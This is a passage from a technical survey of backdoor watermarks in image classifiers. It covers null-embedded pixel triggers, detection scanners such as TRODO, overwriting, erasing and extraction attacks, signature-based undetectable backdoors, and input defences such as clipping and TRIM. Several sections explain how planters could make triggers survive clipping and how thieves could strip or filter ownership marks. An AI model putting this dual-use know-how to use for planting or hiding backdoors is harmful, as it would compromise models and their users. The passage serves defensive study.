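Such a search should probably look for the null-embedded half of the mark, because few other extreme patterns leave a marked model's answers correct. In the appendix table, read with its headings swapped back, marked models on the four image tasks gave the correct label for only 1.3% to 10.2% of images on average when the images carried a random extreme square that nobody had trained the models on. The inspector would therefore replace the target label t in the loss with each image's correct label y:

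ℓ(f(x'), y)

and search for a square of extreme values that makes this as small as possible. The inspector would need clean images with correct labels, which Neural Cleanse already assumes are available. Saturation could still flatten the loss, and the position and the 36 signs would still be unknown.

A faster first step would be to set one pixel at a time to −2000 or 2000 and record how many digits the model still classifies correctly. A 28 × 28 image requires 1,568 tests, which would take about 12 minutes at the 0.45 seconds Li and colleagues measured for checking a mark on 1,000 digits. If accuracy fell less for extreme pixels inside the owner's square, or for those with the signs the owner had chosen, the results would reveal the square's position or part of the code.

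They might reveal nothing, because the owner trains the model to ignore the complete pattern, and a single pixel from it could be as disruptive as any other. Li and colleagues tried neither search in their detection tests. They showed that two general tools failed on the mark, but not that a search aimed at it would fail.

The size of the models also limits the conclusion. The larger mark that Li and colleagues propose for ImageNet, 24 × 24 pixels, would cover only about 1.1% of a 224 × 224 photograph, which should make it easier to detect with a method that looks for small areas. But a larger image also has room for many more natural triggers, and a deeper network may respond differently to extreme values. The results from small networks don't show which effect would be stronger.

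### Scanners that don't reconstruct a trigger

Some detectors don't try to rebuild the trigger, so they don't have to choose a pixel range for it. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) describes one such detector, TRODO. It is based on the idea that backdoored classifiers have blind spots, which are regions where the model confidently labels an image that belongs to none of its classes.

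TRODO tests for blind spots in four steps:

1. It distorts clean images so heavily that they no longer belong to any class. If the inspector has no suitable images, it distorts pictures from an unrelated collection.
2. It records the highest probability that the model gives to any label. With ten labels, this should be close to 0.1 for a meaningless image.
3. It makes a small change to each image, in ten gradient steps, to raise that probability as far as possible.
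4. It averages the increase over all the images and reports a backdoor if the result exceeds a threshold.

The inspector uses a separate clean model to set the threshold and the size of the change, choosing the smallest size that raises the average probability to 0.5.

On backdoors that send every image to one label, TRODO classified 90.7% of models correctly when it had some clean images and 79.4% when it had none, compared with 55.0% for Neural Cleanse. TRODO's advantage was smaller on the TrojAI programme's image classifiers, and K-Arm was more accurate in three of the five rounds in which Mirzaei and colleagues compared the two.

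The TRODO paper's own test models contained eight kinds of backdoor, including patches, blended patterns, warps and colour changes. The paper describes none of them as using out-of-range values, so TRODO's accuracy on those models can't be assumed to hold for a trigger such as a square of pixels set to 2000.

One of their theorems states that, for linear models and a simplified type of two-layer network, a backdoored model's sensitivity to small changes grows at least in proportion to the trigger's size. A square of ±2000 is 2,000 times as large as one of ±1, so the theorem might suggest that an extreme trigger would be especially easy to detect.

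However, this can't hold for very large triggers even in the simplest linear model. Suppose the input is a single number x and the output is w·x, where w is the only weight. Clean inputs average 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and should all give an output of 0. A tenth as many training examples have a trigger of size t added and should give an output of 1. The weight that minimises the squared errors is

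w = 0.1t / (1.1 + 0.1t²)

| Trigger size t | Weight w |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 |
| 3 | 0.150 |
| 2000 | 0.0005 |

The weight is also the model's sensitivity, since it determines how much a small change in the input changes the output. As the trigger gets larger, sensitivity first rises and then falls, because a very large trigger needs hardly any weight to produce the desired output. The model with the extreme trigger is the least sensitive of the three.

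TRODO makes only modest changes to its images, so it could miss a backdoor that has little detectable effect near ordinary pixel values. Allowing larger changes might not help, because extreme values make unmarked models very confident too. A null embedding might disturb the model in a way that TRODO can detect, but only a test on marked models would show whether it does.

FreeEagle searches the network's intermediate values for each class, so it needs no limit on pixel values. It looks for a class that produces unusually high probabilities. It scored 76.3% in Mirzaei and colleagues' comparison, but on the same eight kinds of backdoor.

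Other scanners learn from examples. In *Universal Litmus Patterns*, Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2020) feed a fixed set of patterns to a network and use its response to judge whether it has a backdoor. Mirzaei and colleagues describe this method as training a second classifier on many clean and backdoored models, and say that such detectors do well on familiar attacks but poorly on new ones. That weakness may matter less for a published scheme, because an inspector could train small models with and without Li and colleagues' mark and teach a detector to tell them apart. This would take a lot of computing, and even if the detector were right, a thief would still not know the mark's position, code or label.

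## Whether a backdoor can be copied, overwritten or erased

A thief who can't find the owner's backdoor watermark in a stolen model can still try to overwrite it with a second one, remove it with further training, or rebuild the model without it. A thief who has seen the watermark in use doesn't need to search for it.

Limiting which triggers can be used can help against one of the following four acts without helping against another. Reusing a trigger means adding a previously seen pattern to new images. Overwriting means training a second ownership mark into a marked model, so that two parties can claim it. Erasing means changing the model until the first mark stops working. Copying the model means training a new one on its outputs, and the new model may not have the mark.

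### Reusing a trigger from one image

An observer can copy a fixed trigger from one image to another, whether the trigger is limited to out-of-range values or to a small patch. An out-of-range block is easier to copy than an ordinary patch, because searching the array for values below 0 or above 1 reveals every pixel of the trigger and its sign.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes the same weakness in one of its own backdoors, which responds to a fixed secret pattern added to the input. The paper calls this backdoor "highly replicable" because one triggered input is enough to activate it on any other input. Triggers that differ from image to image avoid this weakness. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) trained backdoors whose trigger for one image usually fails on others.

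Proving ownership exposes the mark. Whoever runs the test sees the pattern, and if the thief offers the stolen model as a service, the thief also receives the stamped images.

Seeing the square doesn't let the thief claim it, because Li and colleagues tie it to the owner's private key. The owner signs a short text that contains their identity and a timestamp. Hash functions, which turn any input into a number from which the input is hard to recover, then convert the signature into the square's position, code and label. A judge checks the signature with the owner's public key, derives the square again and only then tests the model. To claim the same square, a thief would need a signature of their own that produces it.

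Li and colleagues consider this unrealistic because the hash function, SHA-256, is so hard to reverse. That overstates the protection at the size they tested, because the thief only has to match the position, code and label derived from the 256-bit output, not the full output. A digit model has about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ combinations of these, and a thief who kept signing new texts would reach the owner's combination after about that many attempts on average. At 10,000 signatures a second this would take about 1,000 years, but many machines can share the work. A judge could prevent this attack by accepting only keys and texts that the claimant registered before the dispute. The 24 × 24 square proposed for larger pictures would also prevent it, because it has far too many combinations to search.

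### Adding a second mark

Before testing their own scheme, Li and colleagues tested two earlier ones. Adi and colleagues' scheme uses a secret set of images with chosen labels. Zhang and colleagues' 2018 scheme stamps a fixed pattern, such as the word "TEXT", on ordinary images. The attacker had 5,000 of the original training images and trained a rival mark into the marked model for ten passes through the data, or one pass for the face model.

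| Task | Image set: owner's mark after | Image set: rival mark | Stamp: owner's mark after | Stamp: rival mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 48.8% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Faces | 53.3% | 98% | 83.2% | 100% |
| Road signs | 98.0% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.2% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

The owner's mark had scored at least 99.8% before the attack. The image-set attack lowered clean accuracy by 3 points on faces, and the drop was about 1 point or less in every other case. In most cases, the thief ended up with a model that was still accurate and carried two equally convincing marks. On digits and faces, the image-set attack also destroyed about half of the owner's mark.

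Adi and colleagues had suggested telling the owner's mark from a rival's by training the model a little more, and they expected the owner's to last longer. Li and colleagues repeated the procedure and found the opposite. On digits, road signs and CIFAR-10, the rival mark still scored 82% on average after the extra training, while the owner's had dropped to 57%.

They then attacked their own scheme, which relies on null embedding, the training that makes a model ignore one extreme pattern. For each of six tasks, they trained ten marked models and tried to add 50 random rival marks to each, for 500 attempts per task. The attacker trained for as long as before, with 5,000 images or, for speech and motion sensors, 2,000 samples. The rival marks reached 5% to 28%, depending on the task, far below the 80% that a judge requires. Clean accuracy fell from 87–99% to 11–36%. Training for 100 passes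 improved both figures slightly on some tasks, but the models remained useless and the rival marks still failed.

These two results are related. A rival mark scores on an image only if the model labels it correctly both with and without the null pattern. Its score therefore can't exceed the model's clean accuracy, so no mark can reach 80% once that accuracy has fallen to 36%. The owner's mark fell to between 2% and 12% for the same reason. The experiment shows that this kind of attack doesn't give a thief a working model with a rival mark, but it doesn't show that the owner could still prove anything about the damaged model.

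Overwriting doesn't always ruin the model. In a footnote, Li and colleagues report that when the attacker used very small training steps on digits (learning rates of 0.00001 and 0.000001), the model kept a clean accuracy of 91% to 95%. The overwriting still failed, as the rival mark reached only 13% to 19% and the owner's mark stayed between 85% and 94%, enough to pass. They report this test only for digits, so it is unknown whether smaller steps would preserve the other models' accuracy or eventually embed a rival mark.

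In their 2019 talk, Li and colleagues presented a theorem that nobody can add a different null embedding to a marked model. The later paper instead treats this as a question of how much training is needed. In one example on digits, training a model from scratch with the new embedding took 100,000 batches of images. Adding it to an already marked model would take about ten times as long, even with all the training data. With 1% of the data, a million batches restored only half the accuracy. The theorem was too strong, but the extra training is still a practical deterrent, because a thief with all the data would do better to train a new model.

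### What happens when the mark leaks

The talk also claimed that a thief who knows the watermark still can't change its label. Li and colleagues retrained marked models of digits, road signs and faces for 100 passes to try to give the true-embedded pattern a new label. All three models still gave the pattern the owner's label every time. Clean accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point, and recognition of the null embedding by less than a quarter of a point.

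They attributed this to the undefined loss described earlier, an obstacle that a thief could probably avoid by changing the software.

In the later paper, Li and colleagues concede that a little training is enough to corrupt a leaked mark. Only one half needs to be corrupted, because the judge uses the lower of the two scores. This concession deserves more weight than the original claim because it is more recent, goes against the designers' own interest, and doesn't depend on a quirk of the training software.

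Li and colleagues propose that the owner train several independent watermarks into the model at the start and reveal only one to the judge. If that one leaks and a thief corrupts it, the owner can reveal another. They report that their models could hold several watermarks without losing accuracy.

The owner has a limited number of spare marks, though, because adding more requires training the model again. In the same paper, a null pattern could cover up to about 10% of the input without noticeably reducing accuracy. If that limit applies to all the marks together, a 28 × 28 digit has room for two separate 6 × 6 squares and a 48 × 48 road sign has room for six. Overlapping squares might allow more. Each dispute before an untrustworthy judge would use up one mark. Spare marks also work only if the training that corrupts one leaves the others intact, and they don't help against a thief whose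 service recognises and blocks the owner's test images.

### Erasing a mark without knowing it

A thief may be able to remove a model's backdoor watermark without knowing it in advance. Aiken, Kim and Woo (2020) report in *Neural Network Laundering* that they did this with most earlier backdoor watermarks, in some cases using less than 1% as many images as the original training set.

Li and colleagues tried three general methods on their own marks:

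- Fine-tuning, or further training on clean images, left the marks and the clean accuracy unaffected after 50 passes.
- Pruning removes the neurons with the smallest weights first. At every level that left a usable model, the mark survived.
- Fine-pruning removes neurons and then retrains. They cut 10% to 70% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer and trained for ten more passes. Both the accuracy and the mark dropped at first, and both recovered.

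The pruning results are partly explained by how the null embedding is scored. The score depends on the model giving correct answers, so damage to the mark usually means damage to the model too, and repairing the model can restore the mark.

A customer may also remove part of a mark by accident. When Li and colleagues adapted their German road-sign models to American signs, the label the owner had chosen no longer existed. They restored the label by replacing the last layer and training for three passes on German signs, and the mark then scored between 92.9% and 95.7%. A judge could do the same, but would need the model's weights and the owner's training data.

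Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Black-Box Model Ownership Verification through Information Theory*, give a general reason to expect marks with unusual triggers to be easy to erase. They argue that training on unfamiliar inputs teaches the network separate features unrelated to its main task, so a thief can remove them without harming the rest of the network.

Their formal version uses mutual information, written I, which measures how much one quantity tells us about another. Let S(x) be what the network extracts from an image x. Ordinary images and their labels are X and Y, and trigger images and the labels the owner gave them are X_w and Y_w. If trigger images and ordinary images never overlap, there is some S for which

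I(S(X); Y) is as large as possible and I(S(X_w); Y_w) = 0

Such a network would have everything it needs for ordinary images and no trace of the watermark.

Out-of-range triggers meet the condition perfectly, since no ordinary image contains a pixel value of 2000. A network would at least come close to the result if its first step clipped every pixel to the valid range. It would treat ordinary images exactly as before, but a value of 2000 would become 1. However, the proposition guarantees only that a suitable network exists. A thief who trains on ordinary images without knowing the trigger might not arrive at one.

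Hu and colleagues marked CIFAR-10 classifiers in several ways and attacked 20 of each kind, using a fifth of the training data. One attack was distillation, in which the attacker trains a new model to imitate the original's outputs. The table gives the share of attacked models that the ownership test still identified, at a threshold that wrongly flagged at most one of 20 unmarked models. EWE and MEA-Defender are marking methods whose triggers resemble ordinary training images.

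| Mark | Clean accuracy | After fine-tuning | After distillation | After fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6% | – | – | – |
| Unrelated images | 94.1% | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Stamped logos | 94.2% | 5% | 10% | 100% |
| EWE | 91.5% | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| MEA-Defender | 76.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The two marks with unusual triggers reduced accuracy only slightly and mostly disappeared after fine-tuning or distillation. (A rate of 5% is one model in 20, no better than the false alarm rate.) Hu and colleagues call them extremely fragile against pruning or fine-tuning, yet both marks survived fine-pruning in every model. A second pruning attack erased all the logo marks but left the unrelated-image mark recognisable in 95% of the models. Fragility seems to depend on the attack as well as the trigger.

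A mark can also be erased when its trigger looks ordinary. In another test, Hu and colleagues used 250 rotated photographs from a single class as triggers and trained the model to give them all the same wrong label. Clean accuracy fell by more than 11 points, and fine-tuning still reduced the mark's success rate from 95% to 10%.

They attribute this to the small amount of information in a label. With ten classes, a label can carry at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and an accurate classifier needs nearly all of that to give the right answer. Their scheme, TOPMark, instead reads the mark from the probabilities of several labels, so it works only if the suspect service reveals them. It recognised 99.5% of attacked models on average and reduced accuracy by at most 0.3 points.

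None of these marks used null embedding, so the experiments don't settle how easily a thief could erase Li and colleagues' square. The argument about label capacity doesn't apply to the null half, because the owner wants the model to classify null-stamped images correctly. The argument about unusual triggers does apply, but the available tests suggest the opposite. When fine-tuning, Li and colleagues kept the learning rate from the original training, while Hu and colleagues followed a published method for removing watermarks. The obvious next test would be to run that method on null-embedded models.

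### Copying the model without the mark

A thief can also train a replacement instead of altering the marked model. In model extraction, the thief collects unlabelled pictures, labels them with the marked model and trains a new model on them. The new model can learn the backdoor only if some of those pictures activate it.

Li and colleagues tried this on a marked road-sign model with a clean accuracy of 96.1%, using pictures that weren't road signs:

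| Source of pictures | 50,000 pictures | 100,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 92.8% | 94.0% |
| Faces from YouTube videos | 73.2% | 78.7% |
| Random pixels | 7.6% | 8.0% |

The best copy came within about two points of the original's accuracy, but it needed two and a half times as many pictures as the original training set of about 39,000. A different extraction method needed roughly 500,000 pictures, almost 13 times the size of the training set, to match the original's accuracy. Copying was also slow. A complete attack that started from 5,000 road-sign images and reached 95% took 9.5 times as long as training a model from scratch on labelled data. Most of that time was spent generating pictures to send to the model.

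Li and colleagues conclude that extraction has limited benefits for a thief. That is reasonable for road signs, where a large labelled collection is freely available. It is less convincing where labels are expensive, as they might be for medical scans, because extraction supplies them for free. Li and colleagues accept that extraction solves the labelling problem and is extremely difficult to prevent when the thief has unrestricted access to the model.

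Restricting a trigger to out-of-range values probably makes this weakness worse. A thief who queries the model with ordinary pictures never sends it an extreme value, so the model's answers never reveal the mark. A small patch of ordinary colours has nearly the same problem, since few pictures contain it. Marks that resemble normal data are more likely to pass into the copy. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, EWE was still recognisable in 80% of the copies after distillation, and the stamped logos in only 10%. Li and colleagues say they are looking for a similar way to tie null embeddings to ordinary images, so that a copy would inherit them.

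### Protection from a secret key

Using a secret pattern reveals it. On a rival view, protection against copying has to come from cryptography, and the trigger's size and pixel values hardly matter. Goldwasser and colleagues state this view most precisely. They call a backdoor non-replicable if seeing triggered inputs does not help anyone make new ones.

The definition compares two attackers. Both have the model. One of them can also submit inputs of their choice and receive the triggered versions, as often as they like within a reasonable computing budget. Each then tries to produce a pair of similar inputs that get different answers from the model, and the attacker who saw examples may not hand one of them back. The backdoor is non-replicable if

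P(success with examples) − P(success without examples) is negligible

Negligible means that the difference shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of n as n grows. The number n sets the level of security, much as key length does.

The comparison is necessary because many models have weaknesses that nobody planted. If an attacker can use them to fool a model without seeing any triggered inputs, no backdoor could prevent it. On a model with no such weaknesses, an ordinary fixed patch fails the definition as badly as possible, because seeing the patch once raises an attacker's chance of success from almost zero to 100%.

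Under this definition, an extreme square could come close to passing as non-replicable even though anyone who sees it can copy it exactly. Random extreme squares changed the answers of Li and colleagues' marked image models on about nine in ten images or more. If the definition allows pixel changes that large, an attacker who has never seen the owner's square does nearly as well as one who has. Non-replicability is therefore a meaningful guarantee only for models that are otherwise hard to fool.

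Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for every training procedure there is a non-replicable backdoor that no one can detect just by sending the model inputs and reading its answers. The proof assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, exist. Most modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

The argument relies on digital signatures. The backdoor responds only to inputs that contain a valid signature, which the planter makes with a private key that never appears in any image. Each signature is valid for only one message, so copying it to a different input doesn't work. Making a new triggered input would require forging a signature, which a secure signature scheme makes infeasible even for someone who has seen many valid ones. Unlike a square of pixels set to 2000, these triggers can change only a few input values, each by a small amount.

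Li and colleagues also use a signature, but they use it to prove who chose the pattern. The model responds to the pattern no matter who stamps it on an image.

Non-replicability can help an attacker as well as an owner. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a firm that trains a loan model for a bank and then sells applicants small changes to their forms that guarantee approval. A customer could not use a purchased form to work out how to alter another applicant's. The bank, too, might find a triggered form in its records and still be unable to produce others for testing.

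The definition doesn't prevent replay, so anyone can submit the same triggered input again. An inspector who has the weights may also be able to see that the model contains a signature check, even though they can't activate the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues call their fixed-pattern backdoor highly replicable, but for certain simple networks they prove, under standard assumptions, that nobody can detect it efficiently even with the weights and the training data. They leave open whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure can be both non-replicable and undetectable to someone with that access.

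They also prove that a planter can convert any network into one of similar size that gives the same answers and that gradient descent doesn't change at all, whatever the loss function. Li and colleagues had claimed this kind of permanence for extreme values. The proof applies only to gradient descent, and a thief who has the weights can edit them in other ways.

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, turned the signature idea into three tools for model owners and tested them with CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers:

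| Use | Measure | With the right key or labels | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership mark | Owner's labels on 100 trigger images | 100% on both | 14% and 0% |
| User authentication | Clean accuracy | 92.26% and 80.11% | 9.91% and 0.09% |
| Tracing leaks | A user's own labels on 100 trigger images | 100% on both | 10.04% and 0.10% on average |

For the last use, they simulated 100 customers, each with a copy that gives its own set of labels to the trigger images. A leaked copy would be traceable to its customer, since the closest match to another customer's labels was 23% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on ImageNet. None of the tools lowered accuracy for authorised users.

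Retraining the classifier can't weaken the mark because the signature check is a separate component that runs beside the classifier. This separation is also the main weakness. Ngo and colleagues' proof that the mark persists assumes that the check stays in place, but a thief who has the files could remove it. Their threat description includes theft by malware or an insider, either of which could give the thief those files, yet they acknowledge that the tools strictly require everyone else to reach the model only through queries. An owner whose model has already leaked would need a mark inside the weights, such as a null embedding.

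Ngo and colleagues say the ownership mark also doesn't stop distillation or extraction. They suggest limiting the number of queries or giving useful answers only to people with a key. Computing time is another drawback. In their tests of the signature-based attack, extracting and checking the longest signatures on ImageNet pictures took up to 25.8 times as long as classification.

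## Checks on incoming images

A backdoor does nothing until a trigger reaches the model, and whoever runs the model controls its inputs. They can therefore run a backdoored model safely, without finding the backdoor, if they block or repair every triggered image. Such checks matter most for out-of-range triggers. Two general search tools failed to find Li and colleagues' square of ±2000 pixel values in a model's weights, but a few lines of code can keep the square from reaching the model.

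### What an image file can hold

An eight-bit image file can't hold an out-of-range value, so a sender needs an interface that accepts raw numbers, such as a web service that takes lists of decimals or a program that loads the model directly.

Some image files don't store eight-bit values, however. A 16-bit greyscale file holds whole numbers up to 65,535, and some scientific formats store decimals, including negative ones. PyTorch's *ToTensor* doesn't rescale 16-bit arrays, so a pixel value of 2000 could reach the model unchanged. Some data also has a different valid range, such as CT scans, which use negative numbers for air and fat. A user with such data has to set the limits to suit it.

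### Checking and clipping

A range check rejects an image if any pixel value lies outside the valid range. It catches every out-of-range trigger, whatever its shape, position or code, even if the user doesn't know that a backdoor exists. The check has to come before normalisation, which changes the valid range. It also needs a small tolerance if the software resizes images first, because some resizing methods push values slightly out of range at sharp edges.

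Clipping is the gentler alternative. It replaces every value above 1 with 1 and every value below 0 with 0, then classifies the image as usual. This is what it does to a 2 × 2 block:

| Pixel | Original | With trigger | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0.2 | 2000 | 1 |
| Top right | 0.4 | −2000 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0.6 | −2000 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0.8 | 2000 | 1 |

Suppose a simple linear model adds 0.1 times the top left and bottom right pixels to the score of the planter's label, and subtracts 0.1 times the other two. The original block adds 0 to the score, the triggered block adds 800 and the clipped block adds 0.2, so clipping removes nearly all of the trigger's effect in this model.

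But the clipped block is still a black-and-white checkerboard, and a real network might respond to it. Clipping preserves the sign of every pixel, so all 2³⁶ possible codes of a 6 × 6 square remain distinct. The experiments with 3 × 3 patterns showed that small black-and-white blocks also make good triggers. A planter who expects clipping could train the model on both versions of the square, so that the black-and-white one works when clipping removes the extreme values.

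Clipping is certain to remove the extreme values, but the remaining patch may still trigger the backdoor. Checking this requires stamping test images, clipping them and counting how often the model still gives the planter's label. Li and colleagues tested countermeasures that alter, scan or copy the model, but none that clips the stamped images. Another of their results suggests that a response learned at one pixel value may not carry over to another, because a null embedding learned at a value of 1 didn't survive when the value was raised to 2000. However, that experiment didn't test the true embedding, and it raised the pixel value, whereas clipping would lower a value of 2000.

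*How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (2022) studies models that generate pictures by removing noise in many small steps. It reports an accidental discovery that clipping the picture to its valid range at every step largely disabled the planted backdoors, while the quality of ordinary pictures stayed about the same. Enforcing a range can therefore disrupt a backdoor, but the clipping was applied to the model's own intermediate pictures rather than to an incoming image, and these models are not classifiers.

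A user who doesn't want to depend on clipping can reject the image or replace the trigger with a colour from the surrounding pixels. The range check has already found every pixel to replace. If all four pixels in the example become 0.5, they add nothing to the score and the code is erased.

### When the check blocks an owner

The same check protects a thief who runs a stolen model as a service, because it stops the owner from submitting the out-of-range square to test for the watermark. If the service clips the values instead of rejecting them, the model receives a black-and-white square and may not return the owner's label, so the watermark can fail. The owner can't treat the check as evidence of theft, since honest services also have good reason to validate their inputs.

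A range check is a simple case of the capsulation attack described in *Solving the Capsulation Attack Against Backdoor-Based Deep Neural Network Watermarks* (Li, Wang and Zhu, 2022). The thief leaves the stolen model unchanged and puts a wrapper around it. The wrapper passes ordinary queries to the model but returns a false label for anything that looks like an ownership test. Customers notice nothing unless the wrapper misclassifies their images as tests.

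If the owner's mark always contains out-of-range pixel values, the thief can detect it with a fixed rule, even without having seen the pattern. For a less obvious mark, the thief can train a small filter on examples of test images and ordinary queries. If the owner has already revealed the secret key in a dispute, the thief can work out the test images and block each one.

Li, Wang and Zhu score a mark's resistance as

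2 × (1 − AUC)

where AUC is the best available filter's AUROC for telling test images from ordinary ones. A perfect filter gives a score of 0 and random guessing gives a score of 1. They tried four simple kinds of filter, with up to 500 examples of each kind of image:

| What the owner uses as a trigger | Resistance score, at most |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.00 |
| A visible stamp | 0.00 |
| A faint change to the image | 0.06 |
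| Out-of-range pixels | 0.08 |
| Ordinary training images | 0.99 |

The score of 0.08 for out-of-range pixels corresponds to an AUC of 0.96. These filters had to learn to detect such pixels from examples, so the score doesn't mean that they are slightly safer than a stamp. A plain range check would separate extreme values from valid images perfectly and bring the score to 0. The result for stamps is more informative because it shows that a patch in ordinary colours is also easy to filter once the thief has examples.

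Li, Wang and Zhu's own scheme avoids the problem by using ordinary training images as triggers, which have no unusual features for a filter to detect. A hash function computes each image's assigned label from the owner's key and the images themselves. With ten labels and 25 images, an unrelated model would match every assigned label with a probability of about 10⁻²⁵. The scheme reduced accuracy no more than the other marks did. With 100 triggers on CIFAR-10, its models reached 92.49% accuracy, compared with 92.47% for models with out-of-range marks. *Measure and Countermeasure of the Capsulation Attack*, a shorter version of the study, adds a collection of photographs on which the figures were 72.39% and 72.17%.

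These experiments measure filtering and accuracy but don't test whether further training erases the mark. It may, since fine-tuning erased most of the mark in Hu and colleagues' test with rotated photographs. An owner may therefore have to choose between a trigger that a thief can filter out and one the thief can remove by further training.

Even a mark that no filter can recognise doesn't prove who owns a model if the judge can only query it. Li, Wang and Zhu describe two cooperating thieves. One registers a false ownership claim before the real owner registers theirs, and the other runs the stolen model in a wrapper that gives answers matching the false claim. When the real owner complains, the false claim has the earlier date. A judge with access to the weights could test the model without its wrapper.

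### Valid pixels pass every range check

Range checks don't stop a patch made of ordinary colours. Clipping doesn't alter values from 0 to 1, so a photograph of a stop sign with a yellow sticker reaches the model unchanged. A narrower range wouldn't help much. The single bright pixel that Gu and colleagues used as a trigger has the same value as white paper or a reflection, so a rule against that value would reject a large share of clean photographs.

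To stop such a patch, a user has to look at how parts of the image affect the label. *Februus* (2019), an early method of this kind, uses GradCAM to highlight the areas that most influenced the network's answer, then removes them and restores the picture. A sensitivity setting determines how much to remove.

GradCAM requires access to the network's internal signals, and an attacker can try to train the network so that GradCAM highlights something other than the trigger. *Februus* reports that training the network weakly toward this goal had little or no effect on trigger removal. It also notes that, in theory, someone could alter an image to mislead GradCAM.

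### How TRIM repairs an image

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Beyond Small Patches*, describe TRIM, a method that needs only the model's labels. The user doesn't need the weights, the training data or any images known to be clean. For each incoming image, TRIM does the following:

1. A general-purpose segmentation model divides the image into regions, such as objects, parts of objects and patches of texture.
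2. TRIM sets aside every region that covers more than a quarter of the image, because it is probably the main object or the background.
3. It paints over each remaining region separately. For small images, it fills the gap with a weighted average of nearby pixels. For larger ones, the image generator Stable Diffusion invents a plausible replacement.
4. It sends each altered image to the classifier. If the label changes, TRIM marks the region as suspicious.
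5. It paints over all the suspicious regions in the original image at once and asks the classifier for a final label.

Suppose a backdoored model classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it has a sticker on it. The stop sign covers 40% of the image, so TRIM leaves the sign alone. Painting over the pole doesn't change the label, but painting over the sticker changes it to "stop", so TRIM removes the sticker and returns "stop".

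Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested TRIM on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-10, a collection of larger photographs in ten classes. They describe the triggers in this comparison as 3 × 3 pixels. Each cell shows the result without TRIM and then with it:

| Trigger | CIFAR-10, attack success | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | ImageNet-10, attack success | ImageNet-10, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain patch | 97.2% → 3.3% | 91.3% → 87.2% | 96.0% → 6.0% | 85.1% → 78.7% |
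| Blended | 100% → 6.1% | 91.0% → 87.9% | 100% → 6.1% | 83.3% → 77.1% |
| Simulated physical patch | 100% → 4.7% | 93.7% → 84.5% | 88.6% → 5.2% | 79.8% → 78.4% |
| Patch planted without false labels | 99.0% → 1.2% | 92.0% → 82.5% | 97.2% → 2.1% | 75.2% → 71.5% |
| Varying patch | 93.5% → 3.6% | 91.4% → 87.0% | 10.5% → 5.9% | 84.6% → 78.4% |

TRIM stopped most attacks in every row where the attack worked without it. The varying patch on ImageNet-10 succeeded only 10.5% of the time without TRIM, about the rate expected by chance with ten classes. The paper reports that TRIM reduced the average success rate on ImageNet-10 from 78.5% to 5.1%, but that average includes this failed attack. When the failed attack is excluded, the average falls from 95.5% to 4.8%, so the reported figures slightly understate TRIM's effectiveness.

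This defense lowers clean accuracy by an average of 6.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.8 on ImageNet-10, because painting over a small but important part of a clean image can also change its predicted label. The loss was greater in one test where the attacker only wanted to cause mistakes, with clean accuracy falling from 89.5% to 76.2%. ShrinkPad, an older method that shrinks and pads the whole image, lowered clean accuracy even more on CIFAR-10, to an average of 73.3%, with attack success at 8.8%.

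TRIM seemed to work better against larger patches. With 7 × 7 patches on CIFAR-10, which cover nearly 5% of the image, average attack success fell to 1.1%, probably because a larger patch is easier to separate from its surroundings. In the same test, with the plain patch, the model's accuracy on clean images was 82.3% without TRIM and 87.2% with it. Repairs might correct a few of the model's own mistakes, but a gain of nearly five points is hard to explain.

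### Where TRIM can fail

The limit on region size works in the planter's favour if the trigger is large. TRIM never examines a region that covers more than a quarter of the image, so a single trigger of that size could pass. The good results for blended triggers don't show otherwise, because those triggers were apparently 3 × 3 pixels too. Raising the limit isn't an easy solution:

| Largest region examined | CIFAR-10, attack success | CIFAR-10, clean images with visible damage | ImageNet-10, attack success | ImageNet-10, clean images with visible damage |
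|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the image | 7.5% | 2.3% | 10.5% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 2.1% | 2.8% | 3.2% | 1.0% |
| 30% | 2.0% | 3.2% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 4.8% | 3.8% | 6.2% | 2.7% |
| No limit | 8.5% | 5.0% | 10.6% | 4.5% |

A strict limit of 10% let more attacks through, even though a 3 × 3 patch covers less than 1% of a CIFAR-10 image. The segmentation model may have joined the patch to a larger region around it. Without a limit, TRIM could paint over the main object and make the correct label hard to recover.

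TRIM was least effective against triggers that differ from image to image. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the success rate of one such attack from 98.1% to 16.3%. With TRIM, a trigger split into several pieces succeeded only 2.0% of the time, because removing some of the pieces was often enough to disable it. On ImageNet-10, a trigger that changed the image's meaningful content succeeded 5.1% of the time.

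If an image contains two complete triggers and either is enough to produce the planter's label, painting over one leaves the label unchanged, so TRIM marks neither as suspicious. In the one test with two triggers, attack success still fell from 91.6% to 3.5%. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy are right not to treat this result as a guarantee, since a planter could train both triggers to be equally strong.

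TRIM saves time by storing a description of each region it has examined and reusing the verdict when a similar region appears. The TRIM paper suggests that this also helps with double triggers, because once TRIM has identified the stronger trigger, it can focus on the weaker one. But as the paper describes it, TRIM would already have stored the weaker trigger as harmless after its first test. It might then reuse that wrong verdict in later images instead of testing the trigger again.

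The same two researchers adapted the idea to CLIP in *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026). Their method divides the image into a grid, alters each cell, measures how far CLIP's embedding of the whole image moves, and repairs the areas that move it most. The method doesn't require the label to change, but the user must be able to read the embedding.

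### A guarantee against small patches

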